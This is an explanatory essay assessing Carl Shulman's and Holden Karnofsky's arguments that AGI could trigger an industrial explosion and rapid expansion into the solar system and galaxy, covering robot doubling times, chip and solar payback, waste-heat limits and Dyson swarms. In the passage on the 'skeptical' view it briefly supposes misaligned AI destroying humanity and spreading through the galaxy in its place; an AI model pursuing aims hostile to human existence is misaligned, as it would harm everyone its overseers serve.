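# Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky on rapid space expansion after AGI

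## What Shulman and Karnofsky claim, and how confidently

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Some forecasters expect such AI to speed up research and manufacturing so much that industry would soon outgrow the Earth and spread into space. Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky have each argued for a version of this, but their versions differ a good deal in scope and in how confidently each man holds them. Shulman starts from factories and energy supplies and extends his argument to the solar system, with a few remarks on other stars. Karnofsky's starting point is the galaxy, and the possibility that people alive now are near the start of a civilisation that fills it.

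### Who they are, and where each claim comes from

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Shulman in 2023 and released the interview in two parts, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* and *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Shulman was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By April 2026 he was Director of Research at the hedge fund Situational Awareness and owned between a quarter and a half of the firm that manages it, according to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a summary of the firm's regulatory filing. In November 2026 the fund's founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was exploring plans to rebuild it, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

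Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and then Open Philanthropy, which he ran as chief executive and later co-chief executive. He now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to his Berkman Klein Center profile, *Holden Karnofsky*. His job includes designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on managing the risks of its models. In February 2026 he published a personal commentary on the latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

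Shulman and Karnofsky belong to the same small circle. Karnofsky ran the funder that Shulman advised, and he thanks Shulman for a point in the essay discussed below. Shulman draws on research into long-run economic growth that Karnofsky has promoted. Shulman also told Patel in 2023 that he had invested in the wider AI industry, though not in AI labs. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be, though none of this counts against their arguments.

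In the 2023 interviews, Shulman argues that robots could build more robots on a timescale of months, and that an industry growing at that pace would soon use a large part of the energy the Earth can sustain. The figures for the solar system come from Shulman's later conversation with Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, published in June 2024 as *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). The claims about the galaxy come mainly from Karnofsky's 2021 series of blog posts, "The Most Important Century".

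### The step both arguments share

Both men's arguments rely on an intelligence explosion happening before space expansion begins. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so that each improvement arrives sooner than the last. Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on whether each improvement adds enough research labour to make up for the next one being harder.

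Shulman's evidence in the first interview with Patel is the history of computer chips. Over the period he cites, the computation a dollar could buy rose a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, while the workforce behind that progress grew 18-fold. On those figures, each doubling took about 15% more research effort than the last. Cheaper computation does not produce more human researchers, but if AI does the research, twice the computation means roughly twice the researchers, so they can complete a job that is 15% harder in much less time. For software, Shulman guesses that each doubling takes 25% to 35% more effort, which is still far less than the increase in researchers. He adds that if research needs other inputs that do not grow with computation, those become the bottleneck.

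Karnofsky calls the trigger PASTA, the "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He explained it to 80,000 Hours in 2021 using the example of an automated scientist, engineer or entrepreneur that could do whatever people do to advance technology, and that its owners could copy and run at high speed. PASTA is narrower than AGI because it need not cover every kind of intellectual work. It matters to the space argument because, on Karnofsky's account, it could produce in ten years, or even one, technology that might otherwise take 100,000 years.

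### How far Shulman commits himself

Shulman is less confident about developments farther from Earth. He bases his claims about robots on car factories, wages and machine prices, and sets aside speculative technologies such as molecular nanotechnology because he thinks he can reach many of the same conclusions without them. He still told Patel that his views were "contrarian and not widely held". He mentioned a survey in which a small majority of AI experts supported the general argument for an intelligence explosion. He also accepted that investors disagreed with him. If they had expected the growth he describes, AI companies would already have made up a large fraction of the world's invested wealth. He predicted that investors would come to agree with him.

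Shulman's claim about the solar system is conditional. He told 80,000 Hours that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as the Earth does. His next sentence starts "If that winds up being used", and he says this would require people to keep building solar panels, machines and computers until the next one was no longer worth its price. He is describing the size of the resource and what a civilisation could do with it. The figure is not evidence that anyone will choose to go that far.

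The end point of such building is often called a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and together capture much of its light. The term fits the scenario, but Shulman does not use it in either of the 2023 interviews.

Shulman has been even more tentative about other stars. In the second interview, it was Patel who used the phrase "colonized the galaxy", when he asked what a far future shaped by AI would look like. Shulman replied that a civilisation descended from today's varied societies would probably stay varied, at least close to home. He described what people might do with more distant regions as "very out on a limb speculation". Patel later asked whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in a war between stars. Shulman went through the physics on both sides but did not claim to know the answer. In both replies he discusses what an expanding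 civilisation would be like, without arguing that there will be one.

### Karnofsky's galactic timeline

Karnofsky makes that larger claim in the first essay of his series, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. He sees a good chance of a "productivity explosion" by 2100, which could quickly lead to a "technologically mature" civilisation. Such a civilisation could send out spacecraft that mine materials, build robots and computers, and set up long-lasting settlements powered by starlight. The settlers might be people or their digital descendants, and whoever ran the process might be able to fix the settlements' values for billions of years.

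To show how strange this is, Karnofsky draws the history of the galaxy as a timeline. It runs from the start of the universe, about 13.8 billion years ago, to the complete settlement of the galaxy, about 1.4 billion years from now. He gets that last figure by dividing the distance to the far edge of the Milky Way by the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and he thinks it is probably a massive overestimate. The timeline also marks life, brains, computers and space travel. If settlement happens, the present falls in the very short period when the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated, and everyone now living is among the first of a staggering number of people. Karnofsky admits that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur, and he was sceptical of such claims for years.

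In defence, he argues that the alternatives are strange too. Someone with what he calls the "conservative" view agrees that settlement will come but expects it to take 500 years, or even 100,000, with civilisations collapsing and rising again in between. A span of 100,000 years is ten times as long as civilisation has existed so far. But on a timeline of the galaxy 1,500 pixels wide, each pixel would cover about 10 million years, and the delay would take up a hundredth of one pixel. Even with that delay, people alive today would belong to the brief period in which the settlement of the galaxy began.

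This argument works as a reply to anyone who rejects the idea because it makes our era too special, but it doesn't support the claim that expansion will be fast. It applies equally whether settlement begins in 2100 or in the year 102,000, so it gives no reason to expect the earlier date. Karnofsky concedes that the slow version is less urgent for people now alive. For most practical purposes, the main question is whether settlement is one century away or a thousand. The case for speed has to rest on the arguments about PASTA or Shulman's robots.

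Karnofsky has another reason for thinking the present unusual, which doesn't depend on space expansion. World economic growth ran below 0.1% a year for nearly all of human history and has exceeded 2% since the industrial revolution. He told 80,000 Hours that he could hardly imagine the current rate lasting more than about another 8,200 years. Growing at 2% a year for that long would multiply the economy by about 10^70, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow at some point, making the present a short burst of fast growth. But this argument is equally consistent with an economy that levels off on Earth and one that fills the galaxy.

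### Does the essay show that settlement is likely?

The stronger objection is what Karnofsky calls the "skeptical" view, that settlement of the galaxy will never happen. He lists ways this could be true. Space travel, or building an industry on other planets, might be effectively impossible. Settlement might be possible but never happen, because nobody wants it or because those who object stop the rest. Settlements might not survive for billions of years. Humanity might destroy itself first, though if the cause were misaligned AI (AI with aims incompatible with human existence), the AI could spread through the galaxy in our place, which he counts as within the spirit of his claim. An alien species might settle the galaxy before us, or might already be here, hidden, and leaving the energy of every star we can see untouched. Finally, the world might be a simulation.

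Karnofsky says the possibilities on this list together "add up to more than 50% probability", though he would "feel very weird claiming they're collectively overwhelmingly likely". Taken at his word, he thinks it more likely than not that the galaxy is never settled. He defends the weaker claim that settlement is "at least reasonably likely", without giving a figure.

Karnofsky defends the weaker statement by putting the burden of proof on those who reject it. He writes that a flat "no way" would take "wild" confidence about the limits of technology, people's long-run choices, the certainty of extinction, or aliens and simulations. That seems right as an objection to a probability near zero, but it is much weaker against a merely low one, because several modest doubts can add up. If five independent obstacles each had a 30% chance of preventing settlement, the chance of settlement would be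 about 17%, even though no single obstacle was likely to prevent it. The essay shows that galactic settlement deserves to be taken seriously as a possibility, but someone who puts the chance at 17% and someone who puts it at 45% can both accept everything in it. Karnofsky says that defending the claim in depth was not on his agenda when he wrote the essay.

### The empty galaxy

The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars and is billions of years old, yet astronomers see no sign of a civilisation spreading through it. This puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, might seem to prove that expansion is less feasible than Karnofsky supposes, because otherwise some civilisation should already have done it.

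He answers that there was probably nobody to do it. He relies on what he considers the best available analysis, the 2018 paper *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. Earlier estimates of the number of civilisations often multiplied single best guesses for quantities such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges that reflect how little anyone knows about these quantities, and found a substantial chance that no other intelligent life exists in the observable universe. Karnofsky thinks this favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, because life almost never begins or almost never evolves brains.

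Rough arithmetic shows why rarity matters so much to him. If the galaxy has 10^11 stars and one star in 10^12 ever produces a technological species, the expected number of such species is below one, and we can't infer from an empty sky whether a species that reaches our stage goes on to spread. If one star in a million produces such a species, there would have been 100,000 of them, all of which failed to fill the galaxy, and the odds for the next one would look very poor. Karnofsky accepts this, writing that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would be "a big update" away from his view, since whatever stopped the others would presumably stop us.

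The finding therefore removes an objection to expansion but gives no positive reason to expect it. If the improbable steps are behind us, the fact that we see no sign of aliens no longer counts against expansion. The remaining steps may still be hard, and the other obstacles on the skeptical list, such as engineering limits, political opposition or lack of interest, are as large as before.

Early in the essay, Karnofsky says he does not think expansion "would necessarily be a good thing", especially if it kept other life forms from ever emerging, and that it is hard to reach a confident view either way. He asks readers for "seriousness about the enormous potential stakes" and disclaims excitement or glee at the prospect.

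## Shulman's case: robots that build more robots

Karnofsky's timeline doesn't specify how fast expansion would be, but Shulman argues it could be fast. Today a country that keeps building factories runs short of people to work in them, so each extra machine is worth less than the last. AGI could remove that limit by running robots and factories that build more robots and factories without human labour. The very fast growth in physical production that would follow is called an industrial explosion. Its speed depends on the doubling time, which is how long a stock of machines, or a whole economy, takes to produce another of equal size. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and Shulman thinks an automated one could double in months. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he told Wiblin that such a transition was "more likely than not" to happen, or clearly begin, within 20 years.

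### From human hands to converted car factories

Shulman's argument begins in a world with plenty of skilled thinking and very few robots. Software can run on every suitable chip at once, but the robot industry that Shulman described to Patel in 2023 made only hundreds of thousands of machines a year. Because people have billions of hands, they would at first do the physical work while AI did the thinking. An untrained worker would carry a smartphone and wear a headset, and an AI would watch the job and talk the worker through each movement.

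Shulman expects a large gain from this. Even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. If hand movements make up about 10% of work, as he supposes, moving everyone into manual tasks would expand manual labour roughly tenfold. He also compares average world income, about $10,000 a year, with the $100,000 or more that skilled workers earn in rich countries, and suggests that AI coaching could raise output five to ten times. *The industrial explosion* (2025), a note from the research group Forethought, also gives a tenfold rise within a few years for this stage. The income gap is well documented, but how much of it coaching would close is a guess, because workers in rich countries also have better machines and infrastructure. Shulman grants that his figure ignores the time needed to build new tools.

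These workers would then build robots, most obviously in car factories. The car industry makes over 60 million cars a year and has annual revenue of more than $2 trillion, compared with tens of billions for industrial robots. US industry took several years to convert civilian plants to military production in the Second World War, but Shulman expects AI managers who understand every step to convert factories faster. He says the car industry could produce a billion human-sized robots a year, judging by mass. The arithmetic is right, since 60 million cars at a typical 1.5 tonnes each weigh 90 million tonnes, or 90 kg for each of a billion robots.

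Matching the cost is harder. The car industry earns about $22 per kilogram of car, so a 90 kg robot made as cheaply would cost about $2,000. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd 2025) put the cost of a humanoid robot at about $100,000 and world output at perhaps 10,000 a year. Todd assumes that costs fall 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar energy. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes nearly 17 doublings, which would bring the cost down to about $2,500. That is close to the car-industry figure, but it requires the solar trend to hold for a far more complicated product while output grows 100,000-fold. Small robots are already much cheaper. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500.

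Evidence about the supply of parts gives mixed support to the idea of conversion. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* reports that many important humanoid components overlap with those of electric cars. But McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* reports that suppliers of many of the costliest components are still at an early stage of readiness for large-scale production.

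Forecasts of the pace differ widely. Todd thinks production could reach a billion robots a year within five years once robots are capable enough, though he adds that it could take much longer. A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million to a billion good robots, because factories and regulatory approval take time. Denain and Rivière (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, studied comparable products, factory building times and component supply in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* According to Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Epoch's supply-chain work found that making 5 to 15 million humanoids a year is plausible by 2030 if demand surges. That is around 1% of Shulman's billion. Production of mature types of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months, and at that pace the remaining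 hundredfold increase would take about six to nine years.

Shulman then imagines a robot industry ten times the size of today's car industry, making 10 billion robots a year. He estimates that this industry would equal about a third of the present economy. Once there are nearly as many robots as people, and the robots work day and night, human manual labor no longer matters to production.

### How fast the system could copy itself

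From then on, growth depends on how long the robots, computers and factories take to double their own numbers. Shulman estimates this from prices. A factory worker can earn $50,000 a year. A robot that matched the best workers and never stopped might do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year. Industrial robots cost about $50,000, so a robot like that would pay for itself within months.

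But that price comes from a slow-growing industry. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years of output. An economy that doubles everything in one year has to pay for its new factories out of that year's output, so capital costs rise roughly tenfold. Shulman expects savings from mass production, better design and removing human labour to offset this, perhaps cutting a $50,000 cost to $5,000.

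To see how much the payback time depends on those savings, suppose that the whole cost of a robot is factory cost and that it does $300,000 of work a year. With a tenfold saving, the two effects cancel, so the robot still costs $50,000 and pays for itself in two months. If the savings only halve the cost, the robot costs $250,000 and takes ten months to pay for itself. With no savings, it takes 20 months. A payback time of about a year is therefore plausible even under fairly pessimistic assumptions, but two months requires the full saving. The wages and machine prices are data, while the tenfold saving is Shulman's judgement, based on past cost reductions in manufacturing.

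The example also values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall once billions of robots competed for the same jobs. Shulman told Patel that financial and physical returns would diverge, and that the physical returns are the ones that matter. He concludes that robots would outproduce human manual labor in less than a year, and that the robot industry would then double in size within months.

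### Chips, solar panels and duckweed

In 2024 Shulman gave 80,000 Hours further benchmarks for how quickly AI hardware could pay for itself. An H100, then a leading AI chip, cost about $30,000, and he thinks its computing speed is close to that of a human brain. If it did work worth $100 an hour, it would cover its price in 300 hours, which is less than two weeks. Fast expansion would raise the price. TSMC, the world's largest chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover that $100 billion in one year, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. At that rate, an H100 would still pay for itself in about a month.

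These are real prices, but the claim that one chip can replace one skilled worker is an assumption. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* uses an estimate of the brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If a human-level worker needed 100 of these chips, the 300 hours would become nearly three and a half years.

For energy, Shulman cites studies of how long solar panels take to produce the energy that went into making them. The leading current types take less than a year, and some take about two-thirds of a year in sunny deserts. Rapid expansion lengthens this payback time, since building the panel factories also uses energy, but he expects progress to more than make up for it. Solar panels cost about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s and about $1 now, and he forecasts that another tenfold improvement or so would allow energy supply to double in about a month.

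Living things copy themselves much faster than that. Cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, can double in as little as 12 hours, and duckweed takes a couple of days. Fruit flies, which have small brains, can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks. Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms breed more slowly, with human populations growing by about 4% a year at best, and that an industry using many different materials might be similarly slow. Shulman agreed but attributed much of the trend to limited food and the time needed to learn. Farm chickens with unlimited food grow to an enormous size in six weeks. Humans need years of education, but an AI that has already learned can be copied onto each new computer.

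His reply explains why animals are slow to multiply, but factories are slow for other reasons. Duckweed builds itself from nutrients in pond water, while a factory depends on mines, steelworks and chip plants. Shulman uses organisms mainly to show that physics allows very short doubling times. They are weak evidence of how fast steel and silicon machinery can copy itself, and his estimate of months does not depend on them.

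### Checking the estimate against industrial data

Binder has since tested the doubling time using US government tables that list what each of about 400 industries bought from the others in 2017. Karnofsky initiated the project that produced this work, so it is not an outside check, but the data are independent of him and Shulman.

Binder replaces all human labour with robots and chips and otherwise freezes technology. Each year's output has to cover the materials that industry uses up and the equipment that wears out, and the rest can go into new equipment. Let x be the list of every industry's output. For each unit of output, let A be the materials used, W the wear and K the equipment required. Steady growth at a rate g then means

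x = Ax + Wx + gKx

Only one value of the growth rate g allows every industry's output to be positive, and it is the fastest rate the economy can sustain. In an economy with one industry, each unit of yearly output might require one unit of equipment and use up 0.4 units in materials and wear. The remaining 0.6 units are added to the stock of equipment, so the economy grows 60% a year.

*The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives a doubling time of 1.2 years with factories working at an emergency pace, after allowing for construction delays and harder-to-extract resources. The time falls to nine months if every plant runs every hour of the week. Binder finds that doubling would take about 20 months if people consumed half of what the economy produced. Switching from fossil fuels to solar and nuclear power at today's costs would also bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

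In Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, but the whole economy takes about a year to double because everything else, such as power stations, steelworks and buildings, has to double along with the robots. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* states the general rule that each sector's payback time sets an upper limit on the growth of the whole. The 300-hour chip is therefore weak evidence for a short doubling time.

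Binder's results support a doubling time of about a year with existing technology. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* reaches the same figure for fully automated factories. Doubling in a few months requires better technology, which Binder expects but leaves out of these calculations. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week, in which the last stage of growth uses atomic-scale manufacturing.

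Growth would be slower at first because today's economy makes many consumer goods and little machinery, and changing that mix takes time. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, energy production first doubles after roughly four years, and the next doubling takes about half as long. Robots pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth. This timeline is hard to reconcile with Shulman's statement that robots would outproduce human hands in less than a year, although part of the gap comes from Binder's assumption that technology doesn't improve.

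Binder also included the option of dismantling existing buildings and machinery for reuse in the model, which brought the first doubling of energy forward by a few months at most. Most existing capital is either housing or already making things people need. Converted car plants might still produce robots quickly, but they couldn't supply the power stations and steelworks those robots would need.

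### Would something else run short?

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the vast majority of economists think growth of 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, is very unlikely. Their main argument is the Baumol effect. Farming once made up most of the economy, but as it became more productive, food became cheap and spending moved to services that had improved less. In the same way, whatever AI cannot improve might come to make up most of the economy and limit its growth.

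Shulman replies that this effect did not stop people from becoming many times richer after the Industrial Revolution. Suppose AI could not help with 1% of the economy, and that this part grew to 99% of spending because everything else had become so cheap. Output of everything else might by then have risen a thousandfold, making people vastly richer. He cites *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI that quantified many of the economists' objections. He says the review found that preventing a huge rise in total output required implausible assumptions about what people value. Binder adds that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since people freed from the other tasks could do that one.

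Much of the dispute is about whether AI will be able to do every job. Shulman says that economists who object often turn out to assume it will fail at some of them. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder argues that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation won't happen, and grants that this may be right. The diagnosis is fair, but it doesn't prove that full automation will happen, which both men's calculations assume. Todd wrote in January 2025 that robots barely had the dexterity of a toddler. By August 2026, Binder reported that they were folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, which is progress but still far from running a steelworks.

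Wiblin asked why decades of better computers haven't already raised growth if computers are going to transform it. Shulman answered that computers could do only a small share of the economy's tasks. Historically, each doubling of computing power brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue. He expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI becomes able to replace people, so his explanation can be checked as AI spreads.

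If factories needed an input they could not quickly make more of, that would be a more serious obstacle than an expensive service. Shulman considered processes that take time, such as growing crystals, cooling metal or running experiments, but told Wiblin he had not found one that would prevent fast growth.

Chip-making is a stronger candidate for a bottleneck. New chip plants take years to build, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, using parts from many highly specialised suppliers. Shulman thinks these firms expand cautiously because they fear a fall in demand and struggle to train enough skilled staff. AI engineers and near-certain demand would solve both problems, but it is still unclear how fast ASML's suppliers could expand. In the comments on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, one reader argued that extra money might stop speeding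 up such a complex industry by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required and that starting more production early can compensate for delays. He also admitted that he had not examined the question in detail and that his broad industry categories could hide a bottleneck.

### Would governments allow it?

Wiblin observed that growth on this scale would eventually mean building the equivalent of thousands of nuclear power plants every couple of months, when the world struggles to build a dozen a year. Rich countries often obstruct even ordinary housing. Shulman answers that some governments would permit it because the gains would be so large. He thinks that if the United States held back and the United Arab Emirates could raise its people's incomes a hundredfold by going ahead, the Emirates would do so, and stricter countries would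 then come under pressure to follow.

He accepts that regulation has held back nuclear power, but sees two differences between nuclear power and an automated economy. A country that embraced nuclear power got somewhat cheaper electricity, which it could not export to the whole world, whereas an automated economy could sell its products everywhere. And no country became militarily helpless because it built too few reactors. He thinks nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, since every major power built them or relied on an ally that had them. With monthly doublings, a country one year ahead of an equal rival would have 4,096 times its industrial capacity. At Binder's slower pace, a two-year lead would mean four times the production. In their Forethought conversation, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in such a race.

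Competition also answers an objection from another reader who commented on Binder's first post. This reader argued that if people remain in control, how much they want to buy should limit growth, and nobody needs a new car every other day. A third reader replied that arms races have no such limit. The objector thought arms races were special scenarios rather than the normal course of an economy, which seems right. Without military rivalry, it is much less clear why anyone would keep reinvesting most of what the machines produce.

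The argument from competition has weaknesses. A small permissive state would need chips and robots from abroad, and the United States and its partners already restrict exports of advanced AI chips. Fear of a rival can also push governments towards a deal. Shulman himself says that each bloc would probably dislike being helpless more than enjoy being dominant, which makes agreements possible. Vasco Grilo, who liked Binder's work, thinks it shows that an industrial explosion is possible but that readers can learn "very little about its likelihood" from it (Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*).

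Shulman does not expect, or want, the fastest possible growth. He compares it to having only one election during the whole Industrial Revolution, and suggests that even enthusiasts might prefer the economy to double every year instead of every month. He thinks a significant slowdown is possible if the great powers could limit their fear of one another, and he is willing to debate whether the chance is 10% or 90%. Even doubling every year would multiply output about a thousandfold in a decade. If energy use grew at the same rate, it would approach the waste-heat limit, the amount of energy people can use on Earth before the heat released makes the planet too hot.

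## How far growth could go: the Earth, the Sun and other stars

In 2024 Shulman gave 80,000 Hours a rough energy budget for a fully automated economy. People now use about 10^13 watts, a little over a thousand watts each. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Harvesting 5% to 10% of that would supply at least 10^16 watts, or about a million watts per person.

A human brain runs on 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. If computers and robots became as efficient as biology, each person's share of a million watts could run 50,000 AIs with the computing power of a brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots. Hiring 50,000 skilled people around the clock at $100 an hour would cost about $44 billion a year, though Shulman says more than $50 billion. He uses today's wages only to convey the scale, since he expects skilled mental work to become tens of thousands of times cheaper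 relative to food. That efficiency is still a long way off. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a million watts would run only about 1,400 of them.

Harvesting 10^16 watts of sunlight would require covering much of the Earth with solar panels. Averaged over day, night and weather, the ground receives a little under 200 watts per square metre, so panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover about half the Earth, oceans included. At the 40% to 50% efficiency that Shulman thinks achievable, they would still cover about a quarter. All the world's plants and algae capture about 10^14 watts, a hundredth as much. Shulman explains that they capture so little because most of the ocean lacks nutrients near the surface, deserts lack water, and leaves convert sunlight less efficiently than solar panels do.

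### Why waste heat would push industry off the planet

Nuclear reactors need much less space, and Shulman thinks they could supply a very large amount of energy, but heat would limit how many could run on Earth. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. When people release more, the planet warms until it radiates heat as fast as it gains it. With too many reactors, he says, "eventually the oceans would boil".

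By a rough calculation, 10^16 watts is close to the most power that people could use while keeping the Earth recognisable. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 1.4 × 10^17 watts, and the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Another 10^16 watts from reactors would warm the surface by about 5°C, before counting effects such as melting ice. Three more doublings would bring the warming to more than 30°C. Solar panels add less heat, because most of the light they catch would have warmed the ground or sea anyway, but they would run out of room at about the same power.

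Computing would be the easiest industry to move to space, because its product is information, which satellites can send down by radio or laser. Shulman adds that a rich society might choose to keep its oceans empty and put its most energy-intensive industries in space, where there is "not much nature to disrupt". Machines in space have no air or water to carry away their heat, so they need large surfaces to radiate it. At room temperature, a flat panel radiates about 900 watts per square metre, counting both sides. Space has room for a vast number of these panels, and their heat would not warm the Earth.

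### Computing in orbit in 2026

Companies have already begun planning this move on a small scale. On 25 November 2026, the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites (AFP, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at about 500 to 1,000 km (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). A week later, Nvidia announced a computing platform for them (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026). The approval sets deployment deadlines and limits on radio interference, and CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* notes open questions about feasibility and crowded orbits.

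Other plans are smaller or less advanced. A France-based consortium financed by the United Arab Emirates wants to spend $1 billion on 50 Earth-observation satellites that carry AI, according to *Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center* (Amir, 2026). Google's plans still face engineering and financing hurdles, according to *Google Is Moving AI Into Orbit as Wall Street Raises a New Obstacle* (Lango, 2026).

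The full SpaceX network could carry 175 gigawatts of computing, or 175 kilowatts per satellite, according to *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026). The total is less than 2% of the energy people use today. Szondy describes the plan as a way around the physical and regulatory limits on data centres on the ground. SpaceX isn't responding to the waste-heat limit, which is still a factor of a thousand away. The plan fits Shulman's view that computing can leave the Earth early. But factories on Earth would build these satellites, so they don't show that an industry in space could build its own machines, as the next stage of growth requires.

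### Forty-five doublings

Shulman puts the rest of the solar system's energy at about 2 billion times the Earth's supply. This is essentially the Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Going from today's 10^13 watts to 10^16 on Earth takes about 10 doublings, and reaching the Sun's full output takes about 35 more. At one doubling a year, all 45 doublings take 45 years. At one a month, which Shulman thinks better technology could allow, they take three years and nine months.

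Both dates are calculated from Shulman's figures, and he doesn't forecast either. The calculation assumes that energy use grows as fast as output. If half of each doubling in output came from using energy more efficiently, an economy that doubled every year would take about 90 years to need all of the Sun's energy. The calculation also assumes that growth is as fast in space as on Earth. A trip to Mercury or the asteroids takes months or years with present rockets, so monthly doublings would require either much faster transport or local factories that rarely needed anything from elsewhere.

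Almost all of the collectors would be built near the end. They would catch about a thousandth of the Sun's light ten doublings before completion, and half of it one doubling before.

### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which Karnofsky cites, gives the most detailed plan for such a project. Armstrong and Sandberg ask whether a civilisation could build a Dyson swarm and use it to send probes to other galaxies. Their swarm consists of separate, lightweight mirrors orbiting the Sun at about Mercury's distance. Each mirror focuses sunlight onto a heat engine or solar cells, which can beam the power elsewhere. Separate mirrors don't need the strength of a solid shell, but their operators would have to keep them from colliding or shading one another.

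The material comes from Mercury, which is mostly metal. Half its mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would provide 3.9 kg per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. Their energy lifts rock into space, where factories turn it into mirrors, and the mirrors beam back energy to lift more rock.

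Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight arrives back as useful power and that a tenth of this power lifts material. They also assume that half the material is suitable for mirrors and that each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. Under these assumptions, a square kilometre of collectors in full sun lifts about 34 kg a second. In a year it lifts enough for more than 130 square kilometres of new collectors, though these start work only five years later. This feedback dismantles the planet in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The collecting area doubles about 55 times, or once every seven or eight months.

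The largest assumption is that machines can do all of this without human help. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that people will eventually be able to copy anything in nature and automate any task they can perform. They offer the plan as a check on what known physics allows, and they think even a much slower cycle would finish after a few rounds.

Heat is a more serious problem for their schedule. They mention worries about cooling the planet's core, but lifting the rock would also heat the surface. Pulling Mercury apart takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If waste heat were only a tenth of that, and most of it arrived in the last four years, the surface would have to reach about 4,000°C to radiate it away, which is hotter than the boiling point of iron (under 3,000°C). Keeping the surface near 700°C would stretch the work to more than a thousand years, unless the builders found another way to remove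 the heat.

But a swarm may not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely mirror is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. The film for a complete swarm would weigh about a thousandth as much as Mercury. Only half the material dug up would be usable, so twice that mass would have to be mined, and the heat this produced could be shed in about five years at the same 700°C. The struts and engines would require more digging, but a swarm within decades remains physically plausible even if dismantling Mercury in 31 years is not.

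A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would also block the Earth's sunlight. Letting that light through would mean giving up only one part in 2 billion of the Sun's output, but the builders would have to agree to this.

The "six hours" in the paper's title is the time a finished swarm would need to collect the energy for launching the probes. This figure is for about 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes, two for each of some 760 million galaxies, travelling at 80% of the speed of light. Each carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself on arrival. If each carried a 500-tonne machine instead, close to the size of a design from 1980, collecting the energy would take 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their estimates of dust between galaxies and of rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the plan. Ten times as many large dust particles would make it hard to get beyond the nearest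 group of galaxies.

### Running out of atoms

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky asked how long growth could last if people could use the whole galaxy. He found it hard to imagine 2% annual growth continuing for 8,200 years, which would multiply the economy by about 3 × 10^70. He estimated that the galaxy has at most 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, so each atom would have to support five or six economies the size of today's.

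Faster growth would reach one present-day economy per atom much sooner. Getting there takes only about 232 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would do so within 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20 years. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

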